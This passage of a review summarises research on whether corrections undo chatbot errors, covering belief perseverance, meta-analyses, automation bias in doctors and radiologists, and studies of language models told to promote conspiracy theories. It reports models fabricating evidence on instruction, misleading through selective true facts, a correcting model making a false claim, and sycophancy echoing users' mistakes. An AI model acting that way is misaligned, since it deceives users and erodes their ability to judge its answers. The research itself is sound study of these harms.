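The experiment's late readers had to answer nine questions about the accusation before they learned who had made it, which encouraged them to build on it. A chatbot user might see the disclaimer within seconds of reading the answer. Users also know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot, and some will have seen the disclaimer on earlier visits, so the warning is not new to them. But a disclaimer applies to every answer alike and lacks the specific example of bad reporting that the description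 of the blogger included, so moving it above the answer might achieve less than the early descriptions did. The experiment suggests that below the answer is a poor place for information about reliability, but it does not prove that a disclaimer there is useless or that one above the answer would work.

What a user learns afterwards can still help. The retraction came afterwards and reduced agreement with the accusation on all nine questions. People changed their minds when they learned late that the *claim* was false, but not when they learned late that its *source* was unreliable. Walter and Murphy's review of many studies, *How to Unring the Bell*, also suggests that later information can help, since rebuttals worked better than forewarnings.

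Advance warnings have limits, even when they are far more informative than a disclaimer. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang explained the continued influence effect in detail to participants before they read a story containing information that was later retracted. The explanation reduced participants' reliance on that information but did not eliminate it.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People who read the fire and waterworks stories could accept the retraction and still use the claim without noticing, whereas participants in belief perseverance experiments openly kept the belief.

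In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates false feedback on an unfamiliar task, telling genuine suicide notes from fake ones, which supposedly measured their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some participants that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then later explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. The participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed. In the second experiment, observers who had watched everything, including the explanation, also kept their impressions of the participants.

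The researchers called this explanation an *outcome debriefing* because it covered only the false result. In a *process debriefing*, they also explained how first impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited. This generally removed the false beliefs participants had formed about themselves.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) helps explain why. The researchers gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Each included the man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. Two cases are very weak evidence for a general rule, but the students readily inferred one. Most were then told that the researchers had invented the cases, that other students had received cases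 showing the opposite, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship.

In the second experiment, some students had to write down why the rule might be true before they learned that the cases were fictitious. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the students what share of risky answers they expected from good and from bad firefighters on five new questions. The numbers below are the expected share for good firefighters minus the share for bad ones, in percentage points, so a positive number means the student associated risk-taking with success.

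| What students went through | Cases favouring risk | Cases favouring caution | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discredited the cases | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned that the cases were fictitious | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned that the cases were fictitious, wrote no explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

If the students had gone back to what they thought before, the gap would have closed. Instead, slightly under half of it remained without a written explanation, and more than four fifths remained with one.

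Once someone has an explanation, it no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who had pictured the bold firefighter running into a burning building while the timid one stood outside could still picture this after the case studies were withdrawn, and the rule still looked true. Students who had reached the opposite rule had pictured a reckless trainee endangering everyone, and found that equally convincing. In the first experiment, students who had written down a general reason like these held on to their rule more firmly than those who had only restated the two cases.

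This would explain why a process debriefing works better than a plain retraction. A plain retraction takes away the score or the case study but doesn't address the other reasons the person has since found for the belief. Someone who learns how the process works can recognise these reasons as products of the false evidence and discount them. This is an interpretation that links the two papers. Anderson and colleagues did not try a process debriefing on the firefighter students before measuring their beliefs, although they proposed a similar method, in which people explain why the opposite might be true.

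The students apparently believed the debriefing, although it came from people who had just admitted to deceiving them. In interviews afterwards, every student could describe it accurately, and none voiced any suspicion that it was untrue. They thought that the invented cases had happened to illustrate something true. One student who had read the cases favouring risk warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could ever be convinced of the opposite rule.

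Anderson and colleagues do not call all of this irrational. False evidence can draw someone's attention to a real cause they had overlooked, and that cause is still real after the evidence is discredited. But the two groups had moved in opposite directions from the same starting point, and they could not both be right.

Each cell of the table had only ten students, all from one university. Anderson and colleagues cite further experiments that extend the finding to people's beliefs about their own persuasiveness and logical reasoning, but these come from overlapping teams. The results therefore deserve less confidence than their fame suggests. They do fit Irene's case well, because the pharmacist's statement did not change what she had seen for herself when she stopped the tablets.

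### How large the remaining influence is

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a tiny effect after correction. The correlation was 0.05 in size, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1, and was barely statistically significant (*p* = .045).

The table converts this and other estimates into the same terms as the warehouse result. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen member of the more influenced group would rely more on the false claim than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group would. A figure of 50 means no difference.

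| What was compared | *d* | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence left after correction, 1994 warehouse experiment | 1.52 | 86 |
| Influence left after correction, Laurent and colleagues | 0.69 | 69 |
| Influence left after correction, average in Walter and Tukachinsky | about 0.1 | 53 |
| Influence removed by correction, science topics, Chan and Albarracin (2025) | 0.39 | 61 |
| Influence removed by correction, 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and others | 1.14 to 1.33 | 79 to 83 |

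Smaller numbers are better in the first three rows, which measure residual influence, and larger numbers are better in the other two, which measure how far a correction reduced reliance on the false information. The 2017 figure and the later one both come from teams that include Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, but the two figures differ widely. Corrections of scientific claims, on which people often already have views, achieved much less than the earlier, broader figure suggested.

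These two researchers had earlier concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, not successful. In their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, they defend their method against Butler and colleagues. They had calculated a single score, counting the influence that corrections removed as positive and the influence that remained as negative. The score was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

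On that scale, though, zero means that corrections remove about as much of a false claim's effect as they leave. If a chatbot's false claim raises the share of people who blame the tablets by 50 points and a correction takes away 25 of them, the combined score is zero, although the correction has halved the error's effect. Butler and colleagues complained that other researchers were citing the result as proof that corrections barely work, and counted 18 such papers among 52. Chan and Albarracin accept that only six did so, and add that they never suggested corrections had no effect.

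Their reply also gives reason for caution about the view that influence outlasts correction. When small studies with unwelcome results are missing from a body of research, the published results form a lopsided pattern. Chan and Albarracin found such patterns in both halves of their data, leaning in opposite directions. Researchers may be leaving out corrections that failed in one half and cases where little influence persisted in the other. If cases of low persistence were also left out of the 32 studies in the other meta-analysis, its average effect, which was already barely distinguishable from zero, could be overstated.

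False information probably does keep its influence after correction, but on average the effect is not very important. That average covers good and bad corrections, and claims that were central to the story as well as ones that didn't matter to it. The warehouse task is close to a worst case because the false claim explains everything and the retraction offers no other explanation. Chatbots often produce errors of this kind because people ask them for explanations.

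Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective when people considered the source of the misinformation credible, had encountered the misinformation several times, or were corrected after a delay. Irene trusted the chatbot enough to cancel an appointment, repeated its claim to her sister, and didn't hear the correction until ten days later. Corrections were more effective when they came from the source of the misinformation, but Irene's came from a pharmacist instead.

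## The view that detailed corrections work

Most of the corrections in the older experiments were short, like the message that the closet had been empty. Optimists accept the experiments' results but think the corrections were too short, and they expect more detailed ones to remove most of a false claim's influence. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which one chatbot misled people and another then corrected them.

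### Misled by one chatbot, corrected by another

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four online studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned them to chat with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The chats typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants then rated the theory again.

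Everyone in the group that heard arguments for the theory then received a correction in two stages. First, they read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. Then they chatted with a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. This copy had the full transcript of the first chat, including the instructions to mislead, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

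One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their certainty rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

| Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | Study 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Study 2: standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
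| After the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From first rating to last | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other group: after the model argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The researchers adjusted some averages for people's starting beliefs, so the third row is not the exact sum of the first two. In both studies, people believed the theory less at the end than at the start. The same happened in Study 4, which used four other models.

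### What the reversal leaves open

Some influence of the false claims may have survived even though people ended below their starting point, because the corrective chat also gave them arguments against the theory, which lower belief on their own. In Study 1, people who heard only arguments against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those whom the model had misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below theirs. The gap of about 6 points, and of nearly 10 in Study 2, could be residual influence. It could also come from the instructions, because the model that argued against the theory was told to be as persuasive as possible, while the correcting model only had to rebut false claims. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group that received the correction without the deception.

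It is also unclear how much the detail mattered. Participants gave their third rating after both the notice and the chat, so much of the reversal may have come from learning that the AI had given them fabricated evidence. That is a much stronger reason to discard everything a source said than an ordinary chatbot mistake would be.

The third rating was also a direct question about the theory rather than an inference question. In an exploratory analysis, the misleading chats also raised belief in other conspiracy theories the model had never mentioned. The researchers measured those beliefs only before and after the misleading chat, so it is unknown whether the correction lowered them.

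Most participants also absorbed the error less thoroughly than Irene did. Their average belief in the theory rose from about 55 to about 68 out of 100, or roughly from unsure to leaning towards it. They had already written down their reasons for doubting the theory, and they had only minutes to build on what the model told them, whereas Irene had ten days.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that detail matters. The researchers recruited people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some chatted with a Gemini model that argued against their version of events. Others read a list of 15 facts with sources, or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.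 The chat about the event lowered belief by about 7 points more than the chat about pets, and by about 6 points more than the list. The list, though detailed, therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets. Unlike the chat about the event, it could not respond to each person's stated reasons.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) studied something closer to an ordinary chatbot error. A friendly chatbot called Drew told each of 120 people something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a webpage corrected it. Belief fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no reliable difference between the three types of correction. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no group that never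 heard Drew's claim, which matters because many people believe the one about spinach anyway.

The source of the correction did affect how trustworthy people found Drew. They rated it 5.6 out of 7 if it had corrected itself and 4.8 if someone else had. For this reason, Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct their own errors. It is less clear that users benefit, because someone who still trusts a chatbot after an error may check its next answer no more carefully than the last.

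### Repeating the error in order to correct it

A detailed correction usually has to repeat the false claim. Experts used to advise against this because they feared a *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to remove. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration that repetition could do this came from an unpublished manuscript. In that study, people received a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine had worsened.

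The effect has not held up. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried and failed to reproduce a later report of it. In 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found a political version, in which a correction strengthened conservatives' belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, but they could not repeat the result a year later. *Processing political misinformation* tested for the same kind of effect in two experiments and found none.

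This removes an objection to detailed corrections but does not show that they work completely. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* still describes corrections as "generally only partially effective".

Repeating the error may even help. Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, had 52 students rate headlines, some of them false, and then read true versions of the false ones. Some true versions appeared without a label, some with a label saying that they corrected something false, and some right after the original false headline, now labeled false. Belief in the false headlines fell most when students saw them again with that label before the true version, while labeling only the true version made no reliable difference.

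Eye tracking suggested why, since students who had just seen the false version looked sooner at the words that differed in the true one. They were also more likely to be certain later that someone had corrected the headline, and belief fell further when they were certain (*d* = 1.33, against 0.43 when they were not). Some of the benefit may come from longer viewing, because the reminders and labels kept each topic on screen for 22 seconds, compared with 8 or 11 in the other formats. The students also gave their final ratings in the same session, but an earlier study that Wellons and Wahlheim describe tested people both immediately and after a week or a month, and it also found that reminders reduced false beliefs most. If reminders do work best, a company that wanted to correct Irene's answer should show her the false sentence again, marked as false, along with the right one.

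### When a plain denial is enough

Some false claims seem to need no detailed correction. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, who read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were dull, but one accused him of sleeping with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog in the head or cutting down his neighbours' beloved tree. Some participants later read a bare retraction, such as "RETRACTION: John did NOT have an affair". A control group read something harmless instead of the accusation. Participants then rated how likable John was and answered inference questions about him.

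After retraction, the claim about the affair kept 6 per cent of its original effect on answers to the inference questions, the claim about the dog kept 12 per cent, and the claim about the tree kept less than 1 per cent. Only the result for the dog was distinguishable from zero, and ratings of John's likability followed the same pattern. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested whether the remaining effects were small enough to ignore. Those tests were inconclusive, so they don't conclude that the other two retractions worked perfectly.

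This result is encouraging about corrections in general, but not about detailed ones in particular. People can drop one bad act from their picture of John without leaving a gap, whereas the warehouse readers needed the flammable materials to explain a fire. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to make the accusations harder to drop by adding a related fact, such as a visit to the vet to treat the dog's head injury, but two of the three retractions still appeared to work fully. In earlier studies, false claims about people lasted longer when they fitted what participants already believed, for instance about politicians of the opposing party or people with schizophrenia. A one-line retraction of ChatGPT's embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters would probably work for a reader who had never heard of him, but it might not for one who already thought gun-rights groups were corrupt.

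### Misleading people with true statements

A correction that rebuts each false claim can work only if the original argument contains false claims. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. According to an automated fact-checker, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23 per cent in Study 2 to 6 per cent. Those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

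Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of chats in which the model, despite its instructions, made no attempt to promote the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those chats. In the rest, the truthful arguments still had 64 per cent of the effect of the unrestricted ones. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice called *paltering*. Even in the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of the misleading chats raised belief by about 11 points.

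Most chatbot errors are not deliberate, but an answer can mislead in the same way by accident. Suppose the chatbot had told Irene only that some medicines interact with blood-pressure tablets and that dizziness is a common sign of low blood pressure. She could have drawn the same false conclusion from these two true statements. A correction would then have to address what she inferred rather than what she read.

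Companies can build some protection into their models beforehand. In Study 4, the researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

People who talked to a misleading model had little sense that anything was wrong. In Study 1, their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whom the model had argued out of a theory. They also rated the model's arguments as stronger than the other group did, and rated it as about equally unbiased. They gave these ratings before they learned of the deception, and nothing in the conversation had given them a reason to look for a correction.

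### Whether the correction lasts

Costello and colleagues took their last rating minutes after the deception and report no follow-up, so it is unknown whether belief in the theories returned. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) did follow up later. In May 2020, they showed readers of an Irish news site two invented stories about Covid-19 among several true ones. One claimed that the team behind Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy. At the end of the session, the researchers showed each invented story again, admitted that they had made it up and gave the facts.

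A week later, 1,547 of these readers rated four invented stories, two that the researchers had debunked and two that were new to them. They believed the debunked stories slightly less, giving them an average of 18.9 for truth on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 22.1 for the new ones. They were also no more inclined to act on the debunked stories than on the new ones.

However, few readers had absorbed these errors. Three of the four stories had each convinced under 10 per cent of readers before the correction. The app story had convinced about 28 per cent, and 22 per cent still believed it at the end of the follow-up, after a second debriefing. Some readers had also falsely remembered hearing an invented story about a dangerous vaccine before the study. A week after the debriefing, they rated its truth at 35 on average, compared with 16 among other readers who had seen it. The correction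 worked least well for these readers, who are the most like Irene.

Corrections of false childhood memories show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which interviewers used heavy suggestion to make people remember events that had never happened. The interviewers then explained how such memories arise, much as Ross and colleagues did in their process debriefing. The share of people reporting a false memory fell from 56 to 23 per cent. A year later, after people had also been fully debriefed, about a quarter still remembered the event or accepted that it had happened.

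A trial with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore was more discouraging. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used real photographs with false captions. A chatbot led some participants through the steps of checking them. Immediately afterwards, these participants were slightly better than a control group at telling true captions from false ones (*d* = 0.1), but the advantage was gone a week later. The trial mainly tested whether people had learned to check captions for themselves, which is harder than remembering one correction. Jaidka and colleagues also cite mixed evidence on ordinary fact-checks. In one study across four countries, the benefit was still detectable after two weeks, but in another, on Covid-19, it had disappeared within weeks.

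False beliefs can also fade without correction, so a follow-up needs an uncorrected group for comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of AI persuasion on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over five to ten months. Greene and Murphy had no uncorrected group because they did not want anyone to leave with false beliefs about Covid-19 during the pandemic. Some of the decline they saw may therefore have been ordinary forgetting.

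### What ordinary users get instead

Sceptics can accept all these results and still argue that ordinary users never receive such a correction. A researcher who plants a false claim knows that it is false, knows who saw it and can correct it while those people are still present. Even researchers often do less than they could. Greene and Murphy cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the previous six years reported a debriefing that addressed the specific false claims. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) add that few studies have tested whether debriefing fully removes the effects of deception.

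Sometimes users receive only a disclosure afterwards. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book, learned which products were sponsored, and could then change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in one version of the experiment and by 1.2 in another, where the drop could be due to chance. Sponsorship does not make a book a bad choice, so some people had no reason to switch. Still, the result gives little hope that information about a source will undo a decision on its own.

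Optimists can answer that AI has made detailed corrections easier. Rebutting someone's false beliefs one by one used to take a patient expert, but GPT-4o did it in minutes from a transcript. A chatbot that keeps a user's past conversations has the same material to work from. This is a good answer once somebody has identified the error. In the conspiracy studies, the correcting model could see the instructions to mislead, which were a clear sign that the conversation might contain falsehoods. An ordinary wrong answer comes with no such warning, and the correcting model can be wrong too. In 34 of the conversations about Charlie Kirk's death, it told people that nobody had murdered him.

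## Whether users notice the error

Most users have no help when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. If they don't notice the error, they keep believing it, however good the available corrections are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. In recent experiments, people caught between about 20 and about 80 per cent of an AI's errors.

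### Checking a figure against a table

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, such as 533 tonnes for a company's emissions of a certain kind in 2020, and participants were asked to decide whether it was correct. Checking was about as easy as it could be, because the table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. The researchers had written the AI suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables.

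Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors when the figure contained a slip such as two confused digits. They caught about 77 per cent when the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31 per cent when finding the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

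A visible source therefore helps a lot when the user only has to compare two numbers, but much less when they have to know what the numbers mean. Irene's error was of the harder kind, so she could have read the leaflets for both tablets and still not known whether to believe the chatbot. People also didn't slow down for wrong suggestions, spending an average of 54 seconds on those and 55 on correct ones.

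Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to object. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right one, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy did not suffer (68 per cent against 66, a difference that disappeared in the fuller statistical model), because the correct figures they left alone made up for the errors they missed. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at judging the figures.

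Some participants presumably noticed that a figure was wrong but left it because they did not want to look for the right one. A chatbot user who doubts an answer nearly always has to look for the right one too. If Irene had doubted the answer about her tablets, she would have been left without an answer and had to find one herself. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people find errors and correct them, which a company can arrange with its staff but a person asking about a dizzy spell cannot.

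### Wrong answers that feel right

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their results don't show whether the suggestions made people perform worse than they would have alone. Shaw and Nave included that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

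Participants could consult GPT-4o in the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first study, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

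| Puzzles answered correctly (per cent) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 3, without pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, with pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The 80 per cent figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. People without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, and many who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have reached it alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure. But that average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In the later studies, people who rarely used the chatbot did about as well as people without one, so the loss on puzzles where people consulted it was probably about twice as large.

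The chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, people who used it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among people without it, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not reliably fall as people received more wrong answers. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A user who checks only the answers that feel doubtful would have had little reason to check the wrong ones.

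It may be fair to test people on errors designed to feel right, because chatbots learn from what people write and so may often make errors of this kind. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models. Before ChatGPT's release, the two error patterns across question types had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. If people and models make similar errors, users will tend to miss the errors that the model is likely to make.

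A chatbot can also pick up an error from the user during the conversation. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. The more wrong items a person started with, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended. People's final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of their own mistakes. When users were trained in how chatbots defer to them, the advice still repeated wrong items, but it less often put them in the same position as the user had.

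### Doctors with flawed advice

Doctors should be better at noticing AI errors than volunteers solving a puzzle, especially if they have learned how language models fail. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

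Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Participating doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 90.5 per cent with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones, an adjusted gap of 18 points.

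If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases where they appeared, doctors in the flawed group chose the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. That is nearly 30 points worse than with good advice, but they still usually avoided the wrong diagnosis, either because they caught the error or because they never consulted the recommendation. This is a rough estimate, since each group had only 22 doctors.

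The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good help. The trial did not measure how well the doctors would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the level without advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, so a doctor who ignored AI altogether would lose that benefit.

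### What helps people notice

Experience helps, but even very experienced users often get cases wrong when the AI does. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the least and the most experienced radiologists did about equally well, rating 80 and 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

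Defenders of human oversight can argue that people take more care in their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies of AI systems that explain their output and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and an incentive to hurry. Some studies of experts doing realistic tasks also found automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker. This is a good reason not to apply detection rates from online volunteers directly to hospitals. But it doesn't explain the mammogram results, since reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job.

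There is still little evidence from actual clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, researchers tried to identify from specialists' notes which consultations the chatbot had assisted, and did little better than chance. The doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale, but the comparison does not show how often the chatbot was wrong or whether the doctors noticed its errors.

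Shaw and Nave's participants rejected far more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received pay and feedback. In Study 3, some of the 450 people tested online earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the ordinary condition. They were also slightly more likely to follow its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

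Wrong advice still lowered people's accuracy by as much as before. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy to 64 per cent on puzzles people did without a chatbot. Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none in the ordinary condition, and 19 points lower with pay and feedback. Each person did only one puzzle without a chatbot, so the wider gap may not be real, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed.

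The feedback in this treatment seems to have mattered more than the bonus. When Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus without feedback, it had no meaningful effect. That bonus was small (75 pence for the most accurate tenth), so a larger one might still help. Chatbot users rarely get this kind of feedback. For example, nobody told Irene within seconds whether the answer about her tablets was right.

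After noticing a chatbot's error, a user must still reject the claim, undo the inferences drawn from it and avoid taking the claim up again. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a user who notices 42 per cent of errors, as in the best condition, fully corrects about 31 per cent of all the errors. At the ordinary noticing rate of 20 per cent, the user fully corrects about 15 per cent.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 per cent), though the time limit reduced the number of puzzles they got right, with or without the chatbot. The FDA's guidance states that automation bias increases under urgency. The study is only weak evidence against this, because a timed puzzle is a poor model of an emergency ward.

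People's attitudes to AI also affect whether they notice its errors. In the study by Beck and colleagues, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but did better overall. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first two studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing people a system's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

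*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that users were warier of an AI tool when they had seen it fail more often. In the study, 577 American adults each saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

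Participants' bids for the chance to use the tool were 6 cents lower after five failures than after one. If the tool's record had carried over exactly to their own attempts, the value of that chance would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reasons to bid cautiously whatever its record. Still, they reacted only mildly to failures that the researchers had pointed out.

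Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. So a user who sees a chatbot make an elementary mistake may not treat it as a special warning.

### Whether practice with AI builds the skill

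A chatbot could in principle teach people to catch errors themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines paired with images were real or fake. In each session, participants gave a verdict and then discussed it with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. The model looked up evidence and tried to talk them out of wrong verdicts. Afterwards, participants judged new headline-image pairs without help.

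Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy on the pairs they discussed by 21 per cent on average. But their accuracy on new pairs, which they judged without help, was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at recognising fakes. Rani and colleagues read this as a sign of dependence. Everyone in the study used the AI, however, so we can't know whether people would have got worse without it, perhaps from boredom. The verdicts they gave before talking to the AI in each session did not change significantly over the month. The study is therefore better evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill than that they made people less skilled.

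The training also gave participants little practice at catching a chatbot's mistakes. Before it began, Rani and colleagues removed the six of the original 55 items that the model misjudged. Participants therefore spent a month with an AI that was nearly always right, and many of them may have learned to agree with it. The captions experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, in which the chatbot guided people through the steps of checking, did produce a small improvement, but it was gone within a week.

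*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) has the comparison group that Rani and colleagues lacked. In its second experiment, 349 people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and 318 solved the same problems without it. The researchers then took the assistant away for three final problems, and the people who had used it did worse and were less persistent than those who had not. Checking a chatbot's answer takes the same willingness to work something out unaided, although the experiment used fraction problems rather than false claims.

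### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

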